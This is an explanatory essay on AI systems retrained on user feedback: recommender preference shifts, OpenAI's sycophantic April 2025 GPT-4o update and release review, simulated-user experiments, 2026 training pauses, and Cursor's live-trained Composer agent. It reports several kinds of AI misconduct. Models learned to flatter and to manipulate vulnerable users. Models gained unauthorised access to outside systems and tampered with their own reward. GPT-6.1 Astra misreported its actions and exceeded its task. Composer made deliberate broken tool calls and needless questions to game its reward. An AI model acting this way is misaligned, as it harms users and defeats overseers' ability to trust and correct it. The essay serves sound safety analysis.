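Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in interests, had little effect on accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers intended. Context swapping also seemed to slow the drift at first, but it eventually led to more drift than ordinary training.

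None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations changed them more because they kept showing the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that any influence the system has without an incentive is unlikely to cause harm. In the paper's example of an unstable state, the content that most interests a user, given their present views, might also radicalise them.

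Verifying that the objective works as intended is also hard. Experiments alone can't establish how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate state over more than one step. Designers need further assumptions or a simulator, and if the simulator mispredicts how people change, the system may be trained on the wrong scores.

### Who decides which changes are acceptable

People's tastes change for good reasons as well as bad ones. A listener may discover jazz through a recommendation, and a reader may change their mind after seeing a strong argument. Krueger and colleagues don't want a system to prevent such changes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

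Suppose a listener now values a jazz track at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 initially and at 0.3 after random recommendations. These values add up to 1.4. A pop song with corresponding values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 totals 1.7, so the penalised system recommends the pop song even though the listener now prefers the jazz track. The listener might reasonably object that their earlier tastes should no longer count.

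Random recommendations reflect whatever is in the catalogue, so they are not a neutral baseline either. If most of a video site's content is sensational, the "natural" change in users' preferences will lean towards sensational content. Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids this, but it gives lasting weight to whatever the person happened to like when they joined, which an earlier recommender may have influenced.

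A path-specific objective doesn't require anyone to rank preferences, but someone still has to decide which parts of a person's life are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues consider it acceptable for a recommender to build loyalty by giving good service. A company that profits from frequent visits has a reason to agree, even if some of those visits are compulsive. If the company classed loyalty as delicate, the system would lose any incentive to keep people coming back, including by recommending things they enjoy.

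Some services are meant to change the user. Someone who joins a programme to stop gambling wants weaker urges to gamble, and an objective that ignored this change would give the system no credit for its main benefit. The goal the user stated at the start could serve as a baseline. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed is less reliable, because the system may have influenced their answer. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings has the same problem.

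## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and review before release

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with a version trained partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began restoring the old one four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the new version passed the company's release review, the tests and judgements that decide whether a retrained model can replace the old one.

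Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

### How users' ratings became a reward signal

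OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text, and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

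The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This creates a decision loop, because users rate the model's answers and those ratings help train the next model. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

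A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either criticise or praise it.

| Answer | Main signal | Ratings signal |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, criticism scores 0.8 − 0.3w and praise scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The two scores are equal when w is one-third. Training favours criticism by 0.71 to 0.69 when w is 0.3, and praise by 0.72 to 0.68 when w is 0.4.

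The same arithmetic explains how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose criticism starts with a lead of 0.2, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Criticism stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but with all three, praise leads by 0.04. A developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, so they would have to test the combined model to catch the problem.

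Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for years. He was responding to OpenAI's account in a blog post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The ratings may have had some earlier role, though. OpenAI described user ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback.

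### What the review found

OpenAI's release review had four parts.

1. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
2. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
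3. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.
4. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

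None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the review did not yet include that work. Despite its testers' unease, the company went with the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the case was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

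That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. If testers find something slightly odd about most new versions, a company that blocked each one would release few updates, and OpenAI did not say how many earlier updates had prompted similar doubts. But it could have delayed the release long enough to work out what the testers had noticed and write a test for it.

In mid-April OpenAI had also revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess models for severe risks. According to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune report, the company would no longer test models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would instead rely on usage rules and later monitoring. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI was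 relying more on automated evaluations to keep up with faster releases. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the April fault, since they concerned dangers such as election propaganda.

### Why an approval test missed it

The A/B test measured much the same thing the new reward signal had trained the model to increase. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a comparison based on approval.

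A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose 60 per cent of ratings for the old version are positive, and 64 per cent for the new one. With 1,000 ratings for each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. With 100,000 ratings for each, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the company can be almost certain that users rate the new version higher. But higher ratings don't establish whether the answers are honest or good for users.

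Ratings are still useful for finding faults that users notice and dislike, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings don't reveal errors that users can't see, or harm that comes later. A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that encourages them to quit their job, then regret quitting a month later. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch such regret, but as with recommenders, the system may also have influenced the feedback users give later.

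A test of sycophancy needs a standard other than user approval. One approach is to ask questions with known answers, add a user's belief to some of the prompts, and count the errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used this method on models trained to sound warmer. Their error rate was higher than that of the original models by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief. The 3.4-point difference is a measure of added sycophancy that doesn't depend on user ratings.

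### Two ways back to the old behaviour

OpenAI first changed the new model's instructions, and then replaced the model.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model's behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
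| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it is quick because the model itself stays the same. OpenAI said the new prompt removed much of the harm, but the model still had whatever tendency to flatter it had learned, and the instructions could only reduce its effect. The rollback removed the retrained model from use, but it took longer because OpenAI had to move a service with 500 million weekly users to another model without causing new faults.

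Within two days of release, monitoring detected the flattery that the A/B test had missed. OpenAI mentions early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say which was decisive. Written complaints may have helped, because a thumbs-up button gives users no way to describe flattery.

A rollback can't withdraw advice that people have already followed. It also leaves behind users' ratings of the flattering answers, and OpenAI did not say in its account what it would do with them. Training a later model on those ratings could make it flatter users too. OpenAI could exclude them if it recorded which model version produced each rated answer, much as Chaney and colleagues advised for recommender systems.

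### What OpenAI promised

In the account of 2 May, OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it reviews and announces updates:

- to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- to add sycophancy tests to the release review, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
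- to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- to measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec
- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Its earlier post had also promised users a choice of default personalities and new ways to give feedback during a conversation.

*Executive Summary*, a compilation about advanced AI models, quotes OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5, which offered four optional personalities named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI stated that all of them met or exceeded its bar on internal sycophancy evaluations. The company therefore had such tests by then, although it set the bar and graded the results itself. Outsiders can't easily check whether spot checks now carry more weight, because OpenAI makes those decisions internally. Its promise to block a launch over a model's behaviour was publicly tested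 in September 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Experiments with simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the effect of ratings under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and used language models to play the users. The simulated user rated each answer on a 10-point scale, according to the team's own summary, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*.

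The researchers treated especially good ratings as thumbs-up and especially bad ones as thumbs-down. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. The updated model had new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
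|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user takes the action and enjoys it | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely given any. The results were similar for Gemma-2 models of several sizes, up to 27 billion parameters.

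Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so in a further experiment on therapy-style talk, the researchers let only some users give "gameable" feedback, which a model can win by harmful means. Background text suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. When just 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while answering nearly everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

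Training can produce this split because the model receives the background text before it answers. The 2 per cent rate answers higher when they contain harmful encouragement and the rest rate them lower, so the model gets the highest total rating by giving such encouragement only to the 2 per cent.

Such a model would be hard to detect from averages. Suppose approval rises from 40 to 90 per cent among the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable and stays the same for everyone else. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Someone who read 200 random conversations would see about four with vulnerable users and have to notice what those four had in common.

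Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity did no better, often giving the retrained models about the same scores as the original. In the 2 per cent experiment, the differences disappeared entirely. The test questions probably lack the cues that trigger the harmful answers. By contrast, OpenAI's April model flattered users broadly enough that the company saw the problem within two days, and an ordinary sycophancy test might well have caught it.

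### Safety data and a second model as a filter

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harm while keeping the user ratings. Their first method added conversations from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell very little. But the models scored better on the published tests, so a reviewer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem had shrunk.

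The second method used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and keep those it rated harmful out of the training set. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

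In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model learned instead to discourage people from taking their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Suppose, for illustration, that users approve of 90 per cent of false confirmations, 60 per cent of attempts to change their minds and 20 per cent of honest error messages. Once the filter removes the false confirmations, trying to change the user's mind earns the most approval. The filter was also bad at recognising such attempts as harmful.

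Filtering had a different weakness in the therapy and political conversations. It removed many of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline answers to give openly harmful ones.

The researchers also let some models write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user, so a reviewer who checked it for bad intent could be reassured.

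### How far simulated users resemble people

Williams and colleagues ran no trials with real users, partly because encouraging real people to harm themselves would be unethical. They also call the advice scenario unrealistic, because the simulated user always had a good experience after taking the risk. They support their findings by citing a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback produced models that misled real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, since the model usually has no information about the particular evaluator.

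*PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations between models and real people with conversations between models and simulated users. The models were more sycophantic than the people but less sycophantic than the simulated users. With real people, each side's sycophancy increased the other's, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next answer. Since Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns, this difference may have had little effect on their results. It matters more for a company that wants to use simulated users instead of running a longer trial with people, because the simulation could fail to reproduce this mutual increase.

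Repeated training may also go wrong without gameable users. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026) argues this for models that train repeatedly on their own harmless outputs. In one of its experiments, a model trains continuously on feedback from simulated users who give friendly, general praise and accept refusals without complaint. A filter for harmful requests or manipulative answers would at first find little to remove from such data.

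### Pausing the training itself

A release review can stop a finished model, but the company may keep training others the same way. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also paused reinforcement learning after their models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Much of this training scores models on practice tasks, called environments, rather than on users' reactions, but the pauses are still a useful comparison because they show what a company can do between rounds of training.

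| Intervention in 2026 | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Repaired environments had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as intended |
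| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | New automatic monitoring, and manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Further safeguards |

Neither company stopped everything. OpenAI said in *Pacing our model development* that the two-week pause did not cover all research, training or customer products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards in more detail. Automatic monitors had to cover all reinforcement learning with tools above a certain capability level. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity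 it monitored.

These measures did not prevent another incident on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, the response took much longer than the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then began the wider pause, which ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

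Before it resumed training, OpenAI had AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its most capable models without internet access. It will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but it has not described those safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

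Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the findings in October.

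### Changing what the training rewards

A pause does not change the reward signal, so training will produce the same habits when it resumes unless the company changes something else. OpenAI's pauses mostly limited what its models could reach, although the company also said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour. Anthropic focused more on the training tasks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback during training, long before any user was affected. In February the company found signs of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in a way that does not serve its purpose. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before these habits appeared,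 and changed the training environments that had produced them.

By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments it was using and restored these only after repairing them. The process still depended on people, who sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and left a flawed task in use.

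To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The result supports repairing the environments, but the experiment used only flawed ones, and an ordinary training run with a smaller share of them may have a much weaker effect.

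Anthropic's release review had a gap similar to OpenAI's in 2025. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or exceeds its limits.

### A release withheld while training continued

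On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

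OpenAI had promised this kind of decision in 2025, when it said it would block launches over behaviour. It also had better evidence than in the GPT-4o review, when the results were good and the only signs of a problem were a few testers' impressions. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra measured the behaviour that worried the company.

The fault may have been partly a side effect of correcting another, since a model that learns to persist with hard tasks may also learn to continue when it should ask first. Jain told reporters that the model had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

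Withholding the model did not end the training of its successors. The September pause was a response to a separate incident with another model, and it ended three days after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Outsiders would need both versions' results on the same tests of staying within scope to judge whether the delay produced a safer model.

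Repeated attempts also make a release review less reliable. Suppose a faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits five faulty versions, the chance that at least one passes is 41 per cent. A second, independent and equally strict set of tests, used only on versions that pass the first, would reduce this to about 5 per cent. The developers would have to keep those tests out of training and routine development, or later versions could learn to pass them too.

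## Cursor's coding agent, retrained every few hours on its users' responses

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on its users' responses and can release a new version about every five hours. At that rate, Cursor could have released about 19 versions in the four days OpenAI took to start withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT.

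Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a codebase and a program scores the result. Jackson and colleagues say this works well, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell its environment is fake and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there. Training on real use avoids both problems.

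### One cycle

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, known as a checkpoint, to users who let the editor choose a model for them.
2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into reward signals.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
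5. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions. One of them is CursorBench, which uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula that turns a response into a reward. Cursor was more open about Tab, an earlier product that it retrained in the same way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

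0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, and silence otherwise.

The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before retraining, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 490.

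### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor uses policy gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model chooses among possible actions at random, according to its own probabilities. Training then adjusts the model by this rule:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the action)

where the average runs over actions that the current model takes. Data from the current model are called on-policy. After an update, the old records describe the choices of a different model, and the formula no longer holds for them.

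Developers can reweight old records, much as lenders do with random approvals, by counting each action in proportion to how much more likely the new model is to take it than the old one was. This becomes difficult for an agent that takes many steps, because the ratios multiply. If a session has 50 steps and the new model is 10 per cent more likely to take each one, the session counts about 117 times (1.1⁵⁰). A few sessions could then dominate training. Jackson and colleagues add that rewards from real users are noisy, so even fresh data have to come in large batches. They also say that training on old data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

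Cursor could also get on-policy data by leaving one checkpoint in use for a week, but it would update the model only once a week instead of about 34 times. Tab's cycle was even shorter, at 1.5 to 2 hours. The company can collect large batches this quickly because it has more than a million daily users by its own count, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026).

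Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. A colleague's code review may come the next day, a bug may appear the next week, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. By then Cursor has replaced the checkpoint that suggested the edit many times. Tests before release also have to fit into the cycle, which leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that made some of OpenAI's staff uneasy about GPT-4o. Five hours of data may not cover a typical mix of users either, since one batch could come mostly from a European morning and another from an American evening.

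### What the trial figures can support

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, with these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

They give no starting rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals, and don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. But chance is probably not the main worry. Suppose 80 per cent of edits stayed before and the gain is relative, so that 81.8 per cent stayed afterwards. With 4,000 independent edits for each version, the difference would be about twice its standard error. Because edits by the same user are not independent, Cursor would need more than 4,000, but it has plenty of edits.

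The choice of measures matters more. The first two seem close to what the training rewards, so this test could miss the same kind of fault that OpenAI's approval-based trial missed. The share of edits that users keep can also rise because the agent attempts fewer of them. Suppose users make 80 easy requests, where they keep 90 per cent of edits, and 20 risky ones, where they keep 40 per cent. If the agent edits every time, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead in half of the risky cases, they keep 76 of 90, or 84 per cent. The rate rises by more than Cursor reported, even though users keep four fewer edits.

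Nothing shows that this happened in the trial, but the number of edits per request would help to rule it out. A fall in dissatisfied messages has a similar weakness, because people who give up on the agent don't send any. The figures are reasonable evidence that the new version did better on these three measures during the trial, but finding out whether its code was better would take longer than a five-hour cycle.

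### Broken calls on hard tasks

Reward hacking can be fairly harmless, as when a model splits its code into needlessly small functions to improve a complexity score. Jackson and colleagues warn that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects, converts or scores responses can affect the reward. They describe two cases in Composer.

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. A call is invalid if Composer gets its format wrong or asks for a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

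To see why this increases the expected reward, suppose success is rewarded with 1 and failure with −1 (invented values). An honest attempt with a probability p of success then has an expected reward of 2p − 1.

| Task | Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

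When Cursor discards broken calls, a broken call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any task with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. The model can learn to make broken calls without planning to. Training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all actions add up to one, some other action must become more likely. Broken calls could be that action, because training never penalizes them.

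The average reward would be misleadingly high. With 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, an agent that always tries succeeds 69 times and earns an average reward of 0.38. An agent that breaks its calls on all the hard tasks succeeds only 63 times, but its average reward is 0.8 because only the 70 easy tasks remain in the data.

The fault was in how Cursor admitted data to the training set. It resembles a lender's selective labels, except that training rewarded the model for keeping its failures out of the record. Jackson and colleagues don't say what revealed it. Comparing the discarded examples with all requests should have worked, because the discards would have been increasing and concentrated among hard tasks. Cursor corrected the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. In the table, an honest attempt then has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

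### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions would have been useful, since Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to ask never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

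They don't explain the quirk. Perhaps the reward compared each edit with the average edit, though this is only a guess. Suppose Composer makes four equally common kinds of edit, which users accept 90, 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The average is 67.5 per cent, so the last two kinds score below zero, while a question scores zero. If questions replace them, the average rises to 85 per cent, and the edits accepted 80 per cent of the time fall below it too. Composer would end up making only the safest quarter of its original edits. With a fixed standard of 50 per cent, questions would replace only the edits accepted 40 per cent of the time.

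The fault was in the training objective. Cursor had the relevant sessions in its data, but the reward function did not penalise unnecessary questions. The company found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised.

A test before each release could easily miss a decline like this. Suppose the rate of editing falls by 3 per cent with every version. Each new version looks almost the same as the last, but the rate is down by about 14 per cent after a day and 64 per cent after a week. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the decline if the tests also compared each candidate with a version from a week or a month earlier.

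The tests themselves can reward the wrong behavior. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, lists one for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that rarely edited would do very well on it. Such a model should do badly on CursorBench, where half of the tasks call for changes to 181 lines or more.

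### Which faults users expose

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

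That argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. The reward failed to reflect users' dislike of broken calls and needless questions, even though both should be easy cases because users would notice them. Training kept making both behaviours more common until Cursor's staff stepped in. Users' annoyance can help reveal a flawed reward, but only if someone reviews their responses.

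The argument still has some force for faults that users notice. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a coding model from Cognition, a different company from Cursor. The model's results kept improving with more training, but when Cognition's staff used it on real tasks, they found that it overthought problems and checked its work too many times, which the benchmark scores had not shown.

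Retraining on users' responses fails when users can't see the fault. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix an error, and the agent's reward is 1 if the fix seems to work and −1 if it doesn't. A proper repair works 70 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A shortcut that merely hides the error message seems to work unless the user notices it. If users notice 20 per cent of the time, its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours the shortcut. Users would have to catch more than 30 per cent of the shortcuts for training to favour the proper repair. Experienced programmers who read every change might manage that, but people who use an agent because they can't write the code themselves probably wouldn't.

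The agent also sees what users write, which may reveal how carefully they check its work. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to behave badly only towards the users who rewarded it for doing so. A coding agent could in principle learn to take shortcuts only with users who don't check its work. There is no public evidence that Composer did this.

Users may even like some of the agent's faults. It could praise a poor design, or add many tests that all pass but check almost nothing. Complaints won't reveal such faults, as the flattery in ChatGPT's trial showed.

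Simulated tasks can check for some of these things because their designers can include tests that the agent never sees, but these tasks also have loopholes. For some tasks in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent removed a feature from a codebase and the model in training had to rebuild it. In one task, the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Either method could pass all the tests, and Cursor discovered both with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

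### Later models and other developers

Cursor launched Composer 2 a week before it published its account of the five-hour cycle. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training in simulated sessions, with extra penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it. Staff watched for new habits during training and added rewards to correct them. At one stage the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using every tool except the terminal.

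It is unclear how long the live cycle continued. In August 2026, Cursor's product page for Composer still mentioned improved checkpoints "multiple times a day", but the sentence may only summarise the March post. SpaceX bought the company that month and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Use of the editor also feeds a slower loop. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training data for this larger model, built jointly with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which show how developers work with agents. The responses of one generation of agents help train the next, months later. An old copy of Cursor's own codebase got into the training data by accident and gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though the company couldn't tell how large. This matters because Cursor relies on CursorBench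 to catch regressions before release, and a model that has seen the code may score well even if it has become worse at other work. Cursor removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

Public accounts of similar live training seem to be rare. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other developers of language models used fixed datasets or paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop for code completion. The reward is whether a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, and the updated model goes straight back to the user to collect more of these responses. Wider deployment then depends on an A/B test of whether users accept more suggestions than before, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's approval-based trial.

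### When a task outlasts the cycle

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. The training of later models has moved in this direction. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says that the model's reinforcement learning gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

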